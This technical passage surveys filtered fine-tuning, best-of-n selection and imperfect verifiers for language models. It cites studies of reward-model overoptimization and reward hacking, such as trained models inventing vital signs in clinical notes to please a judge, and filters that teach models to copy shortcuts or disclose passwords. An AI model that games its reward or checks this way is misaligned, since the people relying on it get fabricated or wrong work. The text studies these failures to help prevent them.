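| Top 60% | 17% | +0.5 |
| All | 50% | −0.5 |

Light filtering improves on the demonstrators here because it mostly removes the gambles that lost. Keeping less than a fifth of the demonstrations makes the results worse because the gambles that won displace the safe choices.

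Even the strictest filter in this example improved what it measured. The chance of earning more than 5 rose from 10% to 20%. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that imitating successes at a single task can't lower the measured success rate, provided the network learns the selected actions exactly. For a single decision the proof is short. If $s$ is an action's chance of success, the imitator succeeds with probability

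$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}\ge\mathbb{E}[s]$$

where the averages are over the demonstrators' choices. So luck does the most damage when the pass mark ignores something that matters, such as the size of the losses. If passing is all that matters, luck only makes the filter less effective. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but demonstrators choose it only 10% of the time, and the alternative succeeds 10% of the time. Successes are then split equally between the two. Imitating them raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, still far below 90%.

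The guarantee covers one task at a time, but some methods pool recordings of several tasks and relabel each recording with whatever it achieved. Eysenbach and colleagues give a two-task example in which this lowers returns by 13%, and they prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse every round.

### Selecting on average results

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove when conditioning on a result reliably produces it: the world must respond to actions in the selected episodes just as it does in general. Selecting episodes by their winnings breaks this condition, because in those episodes the gamble always paid off.

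Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's own return with the average return of similar episodes. One network sorts episodes into clusters, and another uses the cluster labels to help predict the environment's next response. Training favours labels that carry information about the agent's behaviour but don't help predict chance events. ESPER then averages the returns in each cluster and trains a policy conditioned on those averages. In the example above, gambles would form a cluster averaging −2 and safe actions one averaging 1, so conditioning the policy on the highest average would select the safe action.

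In a similar gambling task, where the safe action gave a reward of 1, ESPER earned 1.0 and Decision Transformer −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, which places new tiles at random, ESPER won 81% of games and Decision Transformer 57%. Using twenty times as much data didn't improve the results of conditioning on raw returns. CQL, which estimates average values directly, also solved the gambling task and won 70% of games at 2048. Programs generated all of the recordings, so ESPER hasn't been tested on the variety of human behaviour. It also needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and its clusters can differ between training runs.

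Human recordings are sometimes easier to filter by the player's skill than by whether each attempt succeeded. A StarCraft player's rating summarizes many games, so selecting players by rating depends less on luck than selecting individual wins. *AlphaStar Unplugged* gave its network the player's rating as an input during training and set the rating to the maximum when the network played.

### Demonstrators who cut corners

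Suppose a developer records bookkeepers reconciling two accounts and keeps only the recordings in which the totals end up matching. Most bookkeepers look for the missing entry, and some of them run out of time. A few type in a false adjustment that makes the totals match, and the developer keeps all of those recordings.

If 5% of demonstrators do this and honest ones succeed 40% of the time, the false adjustments make up 12% of the accepted recordings. If the accounts are so tangled that honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, the share rises to 51%. The usual limit of $1/p$ on the increase still applies, but it is high on hard tasks. Paying demonstrators only for accepted recordings could also raise the share of cheating before any filtering.

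This argument rests on arithmetic, and no published study seems to have measured how much a filter raises the share of cheating in human recordings. Chen and colleagues warn about data from questionable sources and about malicious reward design, but they didn't test either. Researchers could usefully have auditors label a sample of recordings for shortcuts, then compare the share of recordings with shortcuts before and after filtering.

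### Mistakes, recoveries and knowing when to stop

A model trained only on demonstrations without mistakes may not learn to recover from its own. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) lists recovery among the skills that cloning often fails to teach on long tasks. How much filtering adds to this problem depends on the filter. Suppose 30% of recordings contain a serious slip, and 20% of those still end in success, compared with 90% of the rest. A pass/fail filter reduces the share with a slip from 30% to about 9%. But it keeps every complete recovery, and among the recordings with slips, it discards only those where nobody repaired the slip. Ranking by speed or score is more damaging, because people who recover usually finish later or score lower than people who never slipped.

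Requiring every step to be correct would remove all examples of recovering from a mistake, so Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement. They found that the added reasoning, which includes reflection on earlier errors, was an important source of their gains. This finding supports teaching recovery, though it isn't a direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered recordings.

The case for keeping examples of stopping rests on argument alone, but the possible harm from discarding them is greater. Suppose callers to a support line fail the identity check in 2% of calls. Staff refuse 99% of these callers, which leaves their calls unresolved, but give in to the other 1% and disclose a password, which resolves the call. They resolve 70% of all other calls. A developer who keeps only resolved calls accepts 69% of the recordings, so the filter looks very mild. Disclosures rise only from 0.02% of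 all calls to 0.03% of those kept.

However, in every accepted recording where the caller failed the check, the staff member gave in. A perfect imitator of those recordings would disclose a password to every such caller, or in 2% of all calls, which is 100 times the original rate. The $1/p$ limit holds for the set of accepted recordings but not for an agent that meets new callers, because the agent can't control how many of them pass the check. The relevant acceptance rate is the 1% for callers who fail it. A real language model would probably do better than the perfect imitator, since a handful of examples might not override what it had already learned about refusing.

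In *OpenCUA*, an agent can end a task by declaring success or failure. A filter that kept only declared successes would remove every example of declaring failure. The developer can avoid this by counting a justified refusal as a success.

### When filtering human recordings is close to harmless

Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the role of chance precise. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most often that the world departs from its usual response to an action, and $\alpha$ the smallest share of episodes, from any starting point, that reach the target return. With unlimited data, a policy conditioned on the target falls short of it on average by at most

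$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+2\Big)H^2$$

For a 10-step task with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points out of 10 if half of the episodes reach the target. If only one in 100 does, the bound exceeds 10 points, so it guarantees nothing. In a fully predictable world, the shortfall is zero at any acceptance rate. Similar results hold for cloning the top fraction of episodes.

A high acceptance rate also limits the harm from shortcuts. If nine in ten recordings pass in every situation, filtering makes no action more than 1.11 times as likely, so over a few steps the imitator stays close to the people it copies. A high overall rate isn't enough, as the support line example shows, because the rate can still be low in some situations.

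The quality of the success check matters most when few recordings pass. A simulator that measures whether a robot has lifted a cube is hard to fool, and luck plays little part, so even a filter that accepts one episode in six is fairly safe. Filtering sales calls by revenue is much riskier, because a sale depends partly on who answers the phone and a salesperson can win one by lying. Before training on recordings like these, a developer could review a sample of the accepted ones from the situations where the fewest passed, since lucky gambles and shortcuts are most concentrated there.

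## Ranking with a learned reward model: when more selection starts to hurt

When no program can check an output, such as a summary or advice, developers often rank outputs with a learned reward model. They show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a network to give the preferred output the higher score. This score is a proxy for human judgement. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects outputs that the reward model overrates. Past some n, the true reward may fall while the score keeps rising. Mild selection avoids this only if the fall starts after n = 16.

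### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Measuring the fall with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then used each proxy to pick the best of n outputs from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model.

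The gold score of the winners rose with n and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast selection helps at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the benefit shrinks. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

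The slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d^*=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. It returns to zero at $2d^*$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak further out. Gao and colleagues plot the curves but don't list the n at which each proxy peaked. The formula still gives the share of the peak gain that mild selection achieves for any assumed peak:

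$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)}=1-\Big(1-\frac{d}{d^*}\Big)^2$$

| True reward peaks at | Share of peak gain from best-of-4 | Share of peak gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 100% | 51% |
| n = 16 | 83% | 100% |
| n = 100 | 66% | 92% |
| n = 1,000 | 55% | 80% |
| n = 60,000 | 44% | 67% |

Going slightly past the peak does little harm. Even when selecting with a proxy works best at n = 4, best-of-16 keeps half of the maximum gain, and selection becomes worse than no selection only at about n = 34. If the peak is at n = 16, this happens at about n = 4,200.

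Averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. Gao and colleagues show what a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single sample was a rambling answer about mussels. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore also makes mistakes that a person would not. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gap between a real reward model and what people want also includes errors in people's judgements.

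### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the score can't explain the fall. If true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$ both follow bell curves, and the proxy is their sum, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When half of the proxy's variance is noise, best-of-16 raises true quality by 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 when the proxy has no noise. Noise reduces the gain at every n, but it never makes true quality fall as n grows. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

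Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the shape of the curve mathematically. Let $u$ be an output's proxy rank among base samples, from 0 to 1, and $r(u)$ the average true reward at that rank. The average true reward under best-of-n is

$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

Treating n as continuous, the curve turns where

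$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The factor $1+n\log u$ is positive only for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$, or roughly the top $1/n$ of outputs (the top 6% at n = 16). Drawing more samples therefore helps as long as the weighted average of true quality is higher for those outputs than for the rest.

Khalaf and colleagues state that $f$ either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, whatever the true reward, provided it is bounded and never negative. This is too general. If $r(u)=u-0.6u^{10}+0.3u^{100}$, then

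$$f(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{0.6\,n}{n+10}+\frac{0.3\,n}{n+100}$$

which rises to 0.649 at n = 6, falls to 0.580 near n = 50, and then climbs towards 0.7.

The single-peak result does hold if $r$ rises up to some rank $u_0$ and falls beyond it. Integrating by parts gives

$$f'(n)=\int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\log u)\,u^n\,du$$

Dividing by $u_0^n$ leaves the sign unchanged and turns $u^n$ into $(u/u_0)^n$. As $n$ grows, this factor increases at the ranks where $r$ falls and decreases where $r$ rises. So once $f$ starts to fall, it never rises again.

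If a developer has true scores for a sample of outputs, perhaps from a more expensive judge, they can solve the turning-point equation for the best n, as Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm does. In their toy example, $r(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so the best outputs are at the 92nd percentile of the proxy and the very top ones are worthless. If the best output is worth 1, a single sample averages 0.19. The selected output's average value peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, is still 0.67 at n = 16, and drops to 0.27 at n = 100.

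Real proxies can be worse than this. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, sometimes with noise in a quarter of the labels. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was a single unselected sample. In others it fell or stayed flat at first and rose later, so staying at or below n = 16 doesn't guarantee that selection helps.

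### How many comparisons the proxy needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, the average gain is at most

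$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

One term comes from a standard inequality, which limits the gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t>0$. Choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes this limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other term comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of these responses suit the prompt, and the expected best of that many draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above average.

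This suggests letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-16, at 1.84 nats, the theory leaves a wide range for the number of comparisons needed. If 1% of responses suit a prompt, data stops limiting the upper bound at about 260 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues show that such gains are achievable using a design that compares every pair within a fixed set of responses, which needs about 200,000 comparisons.

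In the theory, the true reward levels off as selection increases but doesn't fall. The proxy in the proof equals the expected true reward given the data, so raising its average score can't lower the average true reward. A fall requires a proxy that is overconfident about some outputs, as trained networks often are.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data matters, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward for any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. It rules out much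 faster growth, since $\sqrt M$ explained only 80.3%. The peak could occur at any n in that range, so the results don't show how much data best-of-16 needs.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The language model's size mattered less. Best-of-n helped a 6-billion-parameter model less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

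### The fall on tasks with a known answer

The same fall appears on tasks where correctness is the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports best-of-n results with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open reward model, for n from 1 to 512. The paper also tests subtracting a penalty for unusual outputs from the score. The penalty is the prediction error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary samples. This error tends to be large on unfamiliar text.

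| Test | Best accuracy at any n, reward model | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical output worked better than either method that used the reward model. The reward model seems to have favoured outputs that looked careful. On one GSM8K problem, it gave the highest score among 1,000 outputs to a long, orderly solution with the wrong answer. On another, it ranked a short, correct solution 976th.

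Best-of-512 moves the distribution by up to 5.2 nats, so these figures show a fall under strong selection but not where it begins. At least one output in the top thousandth by score appears in 40% of pools of 512 but in only 1.6% of pools of 16. Mild selection therefore rarely encounters errors confined to the extreme top of the ranking, but it protects much less against common errors.

### Checking the proxy on ordinary outputs

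Before optimizing against a proxy, a developer might compare its scores with expert judgements on a sample of the model's outputs and correct any errors. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show how this check can fail. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, using another language model as the judge. The judge's rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so the judge overrated notes with invented ones. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

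In one version of the experiment, the researchers drew eight ordinary notes, had a stronger model label them in place of a physician, and used the labels to rewrite the rubric. After training against a judge using the new rubric, 19.8% of notes had three or more invented vital signs, and average quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The likely reason is that none of the eight notes had this fault. It occurs in 1.6% of ordinary notes, so a sample of eight would include no examples 88% of the time.

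Their remedy, envelope sampling, is to label outputs that training might make common. It considers a range of reward functions close to the current judge, finds the highest probability each output would have after training on any of them, and samples outputs in proportion to that probability. In practice, they trained a model against the uncorrected judge and sampled from it, accepting its less likely outputs more often. With eight notes chosen this way, the share with three or more invented vital signs fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly, to 0.658. In a second experiment, on agreement with users' false beliefs, 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%.

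These experiments didn't use best-of-n, but mild selection could produce as much hacking as the clinical one showed. If every conversation had the same 1.6% risk of producing a note with the fault, and the judge always preferred such notes, best-of-14 would return one 20% of the time. A fault can therefore be too rare to show up in a small check but common enough that a mild filter often selects it.

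A cheaper check would label only the outputs that win the selection. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried something similar, labelling samples from the model trained against the judge. They found that the envelope's extra weight on less likely outputs was necessary when the judge overrated several faults to different degrees, because otherwise the most overrated fault crowds out the others.

### Training a model to match best-of-n

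The results for best-of-n apply to a trained model only to the extent that it reproduces the distribution of selected outputs. BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, explicitly trains the model to match that distribution. Let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. Without ties, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by a factor proportional to $u^{n-1}=e^{(n-1)\log u}$. The resulting distribution is also the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem with reward $\log u$ and a KL divergence penalty of weight $1/(n-1)$.

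The logarithm makes avoiding bad outputs far more important than finding the best ones. Moving from the 1st to the 2nd percentile adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from the 98th to the 99th adds 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the logarithm and the use of ranks instead of raw scores make the method harder to hack than standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. Best-of-n has both features and still over-optimizes at large n, so these features can at most delay over-optimization.

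BOND's combined loss adds a penalty for unlikely outputs to supervised training on the winners. On a summarization task with n = 4, 8 and 16, it brought the model close to the best-of-n distribution by KL divergence in both directions, while each part of the loss alone did less well in one direction. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch introduced another method, BoNBoN, in 2024. As Sessa and colleagues describe it, BoNBoN trains on the best output and also on pairs of the best and worst outputs, so it learns from samples that a filter would discard.

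A model that falls short of its target, as the RAFT models did, may not reach the point where more selection starts to hurt, even when the selection used to train it would have passed that point.

KL divergence is a poor guide to where a trained model is on the curve. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward, and that a model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A developer who has measured the peak for best-of-n could therefore use the rise in proxy score as a rough warning during training.

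### Repeated rounds

If the model perfectly copies the best-of-n outputs in each round, the selection compounds, so several mild rounds with a fixed reward model follow the same curve as one strong selection. The table applies Gao and colleagues' formula to a proxy reward model for which true reward peaks at n = 100.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
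| 1 | best-of-4 | 66% |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 92% |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 100% |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 99% |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 92% |
| 6 | best-of-4,096 | 82% |
| 8 | best-of-65,536 | 55% |

True quality declines gradually while the proxy score keeps rising, so the score alone can't show when to stop. Real training lags behind perfect copying, so the peak would come some rounds later. The repeated version of BOND has no built-in stopping point, because it keeps updating the model that supplies the samples. Sessa and colleagues report better results than standard reinforcement learning in side-by-side comparisons and on public benchmarks, but they kept the reward model fixed and didn't look for the round where true quality peaks.

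The usual defence is to retrain the reward model between rounds on new comparisons of the current model's outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning, where the gold reward follows $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, that distances add up, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The total gain is then

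$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

Retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gain, so it helps most when the proxy is fragile (large $\beta$) and the model moves far (large $d$). It doesn't recover the gain lost to random noise, which is part of $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions, and the formula must fail at some large $k$, because otherwise the benefit would grow without limit. Retraining on current outputs could also miss a rare fault until selection has made it more common, just as the labels on ordinary clinical notes missed one.

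Meta used this arrangement for the chat version of Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). In each of several rounds, the researchers collected new human comparisons, updated the reward model, sampled several answers per prompt and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. The first four versions used only this method, and later training added reinforcement learning. They trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poetry even as it improved overall. In later rounds they also included the best samples from all earlier versions, which they say helped considerably, though they give no figures.

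## Pass/fail filters that accept wrong answers

Pass/fail filters, like reward models, are imperfect. Unit tests miss bugs, and comparing final answers doesn't separate a sound derivation from a lucky guess. Even a filter with a small error rate can fill a training set with wrong answers if the model rarely produces right ones.

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sampled answer is right and $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong answers that the filter accepts. If the filter also accepts every right answer, Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

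$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the filter accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model solves a problem 5% of the time. Of 1,000 samples, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The filter accepts the 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones, so nearly half of the training examples for that problem are wrong.

| How often the model solves the problem | Samples accepted | Accepted samples that are wrong |
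|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 53% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% |
| 1% | 6% | 83% |

Mild selection doesn't prevent this. At the same error rate, a filter that accepts one answer in seven, the limit for mild selection, produces a training set in which 32% of the answers are wrong.

The average error rate across a training set can understate the error rate on hard problems. If a model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the developer keeps every accepted sample, only 5% of the training set is wrong, but nine in ten of those errors are on the hard problems. If the developer instead balances the training set so that half of it comes from hard problems, the share of wrong answers rises to 25%.

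Sampling until an answer passes has the same drawback. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the later the first accepted answer arrives, the more likely it is to be wrong, assuming that $\varepsilon$ is the same for every problem. In practice $\varepsilon$ varies a lot. On a five-way multiple-choice question, a random guess passes 20% of the time. GPT-J scored 36.6% on such questions before STaR training. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, 43% of its right answers were guesses.

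### What a stricter test is worth

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough measurement of the harm from accepted errors. In the first task, the model had to write a complete project for the Godot game engine from a one-paragraph description. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten families of games and held out four other families (25 tasks) for testing. In each round, the model wrote eight projects for each training description. The researchers kept up to two per description that launched without an error, and retrained the original model on these plus the reference projects. In the first round, 73 of 888 projects launched without an error, which is 2.5 nats of selection, slightly more than mild.

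| Training data | Held-out projects that launch | Held-out tasks with a launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| Plus one round, strict test | 13.6% | 88% |
| Plus two rounds, strict test | 30.9% | 100% |
| Plus three rounds, strict test | 42.2% | 100% |
| Plus one round, lenient test | 8.6% | 84% |
| Plus duplicates of reference projects | 5.6% | 84% |
| Plus a first-round quantity of a later model's projects | 22.4% | 100% |

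The last three rows are controls, each with about as many added projects as the first round. The lenient test opened the project and quit, ignoring errors in the game's scripts. It accepted 887 of the 888 projects, so this run was close to an unfiltered control. Of the 67 projects it added, 54 were broken, and the model launched no more projects than before, so the strict test accounts for all of the first round's gain. Duplicating reference projects made the model worse, so extra practice on working projects can't explain the gain. The last control shows that the gains compound because later models write better training examples.

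A project can launch without being the game described. A judge that played no part in training counted the projects that both launched and implemented their description. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts over the three rounds. The number that launched rose faster, so the share of launching projects that implemented their description fell from about 57% to 34%. The model may have learned to write projects that run but don't implement the description. It may also have begun to produce projects that launch for harder descriptions, which it only partly implemented.

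Zhou and colleagues then used APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests, where they could control the exact share of wrong samples. After light training on 300 solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. They retrained it with 1,300 of its own programs added to the training data, varying only how many of those programs passed every test.

| Added programs that are correct | Gain on held-out problems (points) | Gain if proportional to the correct share |
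|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.46 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

These are averages over 23 training runs, and none of the small deviations from proportionality is statistically significant. If the same proportion holds on hard problems alone, a filter that accepts 5% of wrong programs would lose about half of the possible gain on problems the model solves 5% of the time.

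A follow-up experiment found that wrong programs do some harm beyond displacing correct ones, although the proportional gains might suggest otherwise. Removing a quarter of the original 944 correct programs lowered performance by 0.91 points, though the interval just includes zero. Replacing the removed programs with wrong ones lowered it by a further 1.27 points, even though this restored the full amount of training. Replacing them with copies of the remaining correct programs caused no measurable further drop.

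Drawing more samples doesn't make up for a weak test. Sampling 32 candidate programs per problem instead of 8, while keeping the same number, raised the score by 1.62 points when the kept programs had to pass every test. It had no clear effect when the kept programs passed at least half of the tests but not all.

### Wrongly rejecting right answers

A filter can also reject right answers. In another APPS experiment, Zhou and colleagues discarded three-quarters of the correct candidates for every problem, which changed the held-out score by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Replacing a quarter of the training programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points. Developers should therefore prefer a strict filter that loses some good samples to a lenient one that keeps them all but also accepts wrong ones.

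That advice holds only if enough correct programs remain after filtering. Enough remained in this study because the researchers had drawn 48 candidates per problem and kept the number of training examples for each problem fixed. With only eight candidates for a hard problem, discarding three-quarters of the correct programs would often leave none, and the problem would drop out of the training set.

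Under GRPO, rejecting a right program seems to become the worse of the two errors. Filtered fine-tuning leaves the rejected program out of training, but GRPO gives it a negative weight. If all eight programs in a group are right and the checker wrongly rejects one, that program gets a weight of about −2.6, and the model learns to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO with an accurate checker, one that accepted a quarter of wrong programs, and one that rejected a quarter of right programs.

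| Checker | Groups with no training signal | Average true score of the model's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% | 0.696 |
| Accepts a quarter of wrong programs | 36.7% | 0.629 |
| Rejects a quarter of right programs | 14.1% | 0.608 |

A group has no training signal when all its samples get the same reward. Wrongful rejections gave a misleading signal to many groups that should have had none. The evidence that this leaves a worse model is weaker. The difference in true score between the two faulty checkers is small compared with the variation between runs. On held-out problems, models trained with wrongful rejections scored 1.9 points lower than those trained with wrongful acceptances, but the interval runs from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 higher.

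### Right answers from wrong steps

A filter that checks final answers without error can still accept faulty reasoning. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about the chance that three dice multiply to 180. The dice must show a five and two sixes, which can fall in three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. A model instead claimed that the dice must show 1, 3 and 6, which multiply to 18, and counted only three of the six possible orders. Its answer was also 1/72, so a filter on the final answer would accept the solution.

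Researchers have had people read solutions with right answers to measure how often the reasoning was flawed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Google's Minerva model, estimates that faulty or incomplete reasoning lay behind 8% of right answers on the MATH benchmark, and 30% at the hardest level. The rate was also 30% on problems that the model answered correctly only once in 256 attempts. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), only 49.6% of the 117 right answers that models gave to olympiad-style problems had sound reasoning.

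Rao and colleagues tested whether such errors concentrate on hard problems. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Mathematicians then read 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from.

| Attempts needed | Faulty, according to people | Faulty, according to a 32-billion-parameter judge | Faulty, according to a 72-billion-parameter judge |
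|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The judges found the same trend but marked far fewer solutions as faulty than people did, about half as many for the smaller judge and a quarter as many for the larger one. Adding a model as a second filter would so probably remove only some of the faulty solutions. Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because readers differ in how much rigour they demand. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the faults into six types. One is the "miracle step", where a model reaches a crucial result with no intelligible connection to what came before. STaR's hints can lead to a similar fault, because the model is given the answer before it writes the derivation.

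Faulty steps don't always damage the trained model. Bansal and colleagues compared accepted MATH solutions from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter model, and found that the smaller model's had faulty reasoning more often, by 7 percentage points. Models trained on the smaller model's solutions still got more answers right, and their reasoning was no worse when graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The smaller model could generate three times as many samples with the same computation, and these covered more problems.

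Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found more harm. As they added more of a model's own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, test accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They blamed irrelevant or wrong steps, which the supervised loss teaches along with everything else. To test this, they took solutions that ended correctly and inserted steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer. Training on these solutions produced a worse model than the one that had supplied the samples. Such steps can therefore do harm, but the test used far more of them than normal, so overfitting may still explain part of the original decline.

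Filtering usually makes bad reasoning rarer, because bad reasoning usually gives wrong answers. Hard problems can be an exception, because guessing a typical-looking answer may succeed more often there than careful work does.

### Random noise and errors a model can repeat

The effect of a false positive depends on whether the model can produce it again. Suppose a filter errs at random, accepting each right answer with probability $r$ and each wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever it contains. With fresh samples, the average update on a problem is

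$$r\,\nabla\alpha+\varepsilon\,\nabla(1-\alpha)=(r-\varepsilon)\,\nabla\alpha$$

This update points in the same direction as an accurate filter's update but is smaller. If the filter instead accepts every right answer and a fixed set of wrong ones, which the model produces with probability $h$, the average update becomes $\nabla\alpha+\nabla h$. Training then also pushes the model towards those wrong answers.

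Repeated rounds widen the difference. The table shows results for a model that starts with 5% right answers and copies the accepted samples exactly. The filter initially accepts 5% of wrong answers.

| Rounds | Wrong answers if errors are random | Wrong answers if the same ones always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 5% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 49% |

If the filter also rejects a random quarter of right answers each round, the last column rises instead, to 56%, 63% and 69%.

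Experiments with reinforcement learning support the distinction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and reversed every test result for a random share of the prompts. Reversing up to 20% lowered the average score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two, though the intervals allow larger losses. They chose new reversals each time a prompt came up, so the model had no consistent error to learn.

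Filtered fine-tuning would probably tolerate such reversals less well. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and each pass/fail verdict has a 20% chance of being reversed, 83% of the accepted samples are wrong. A model that copied them would improve only from 5% right to 17%.

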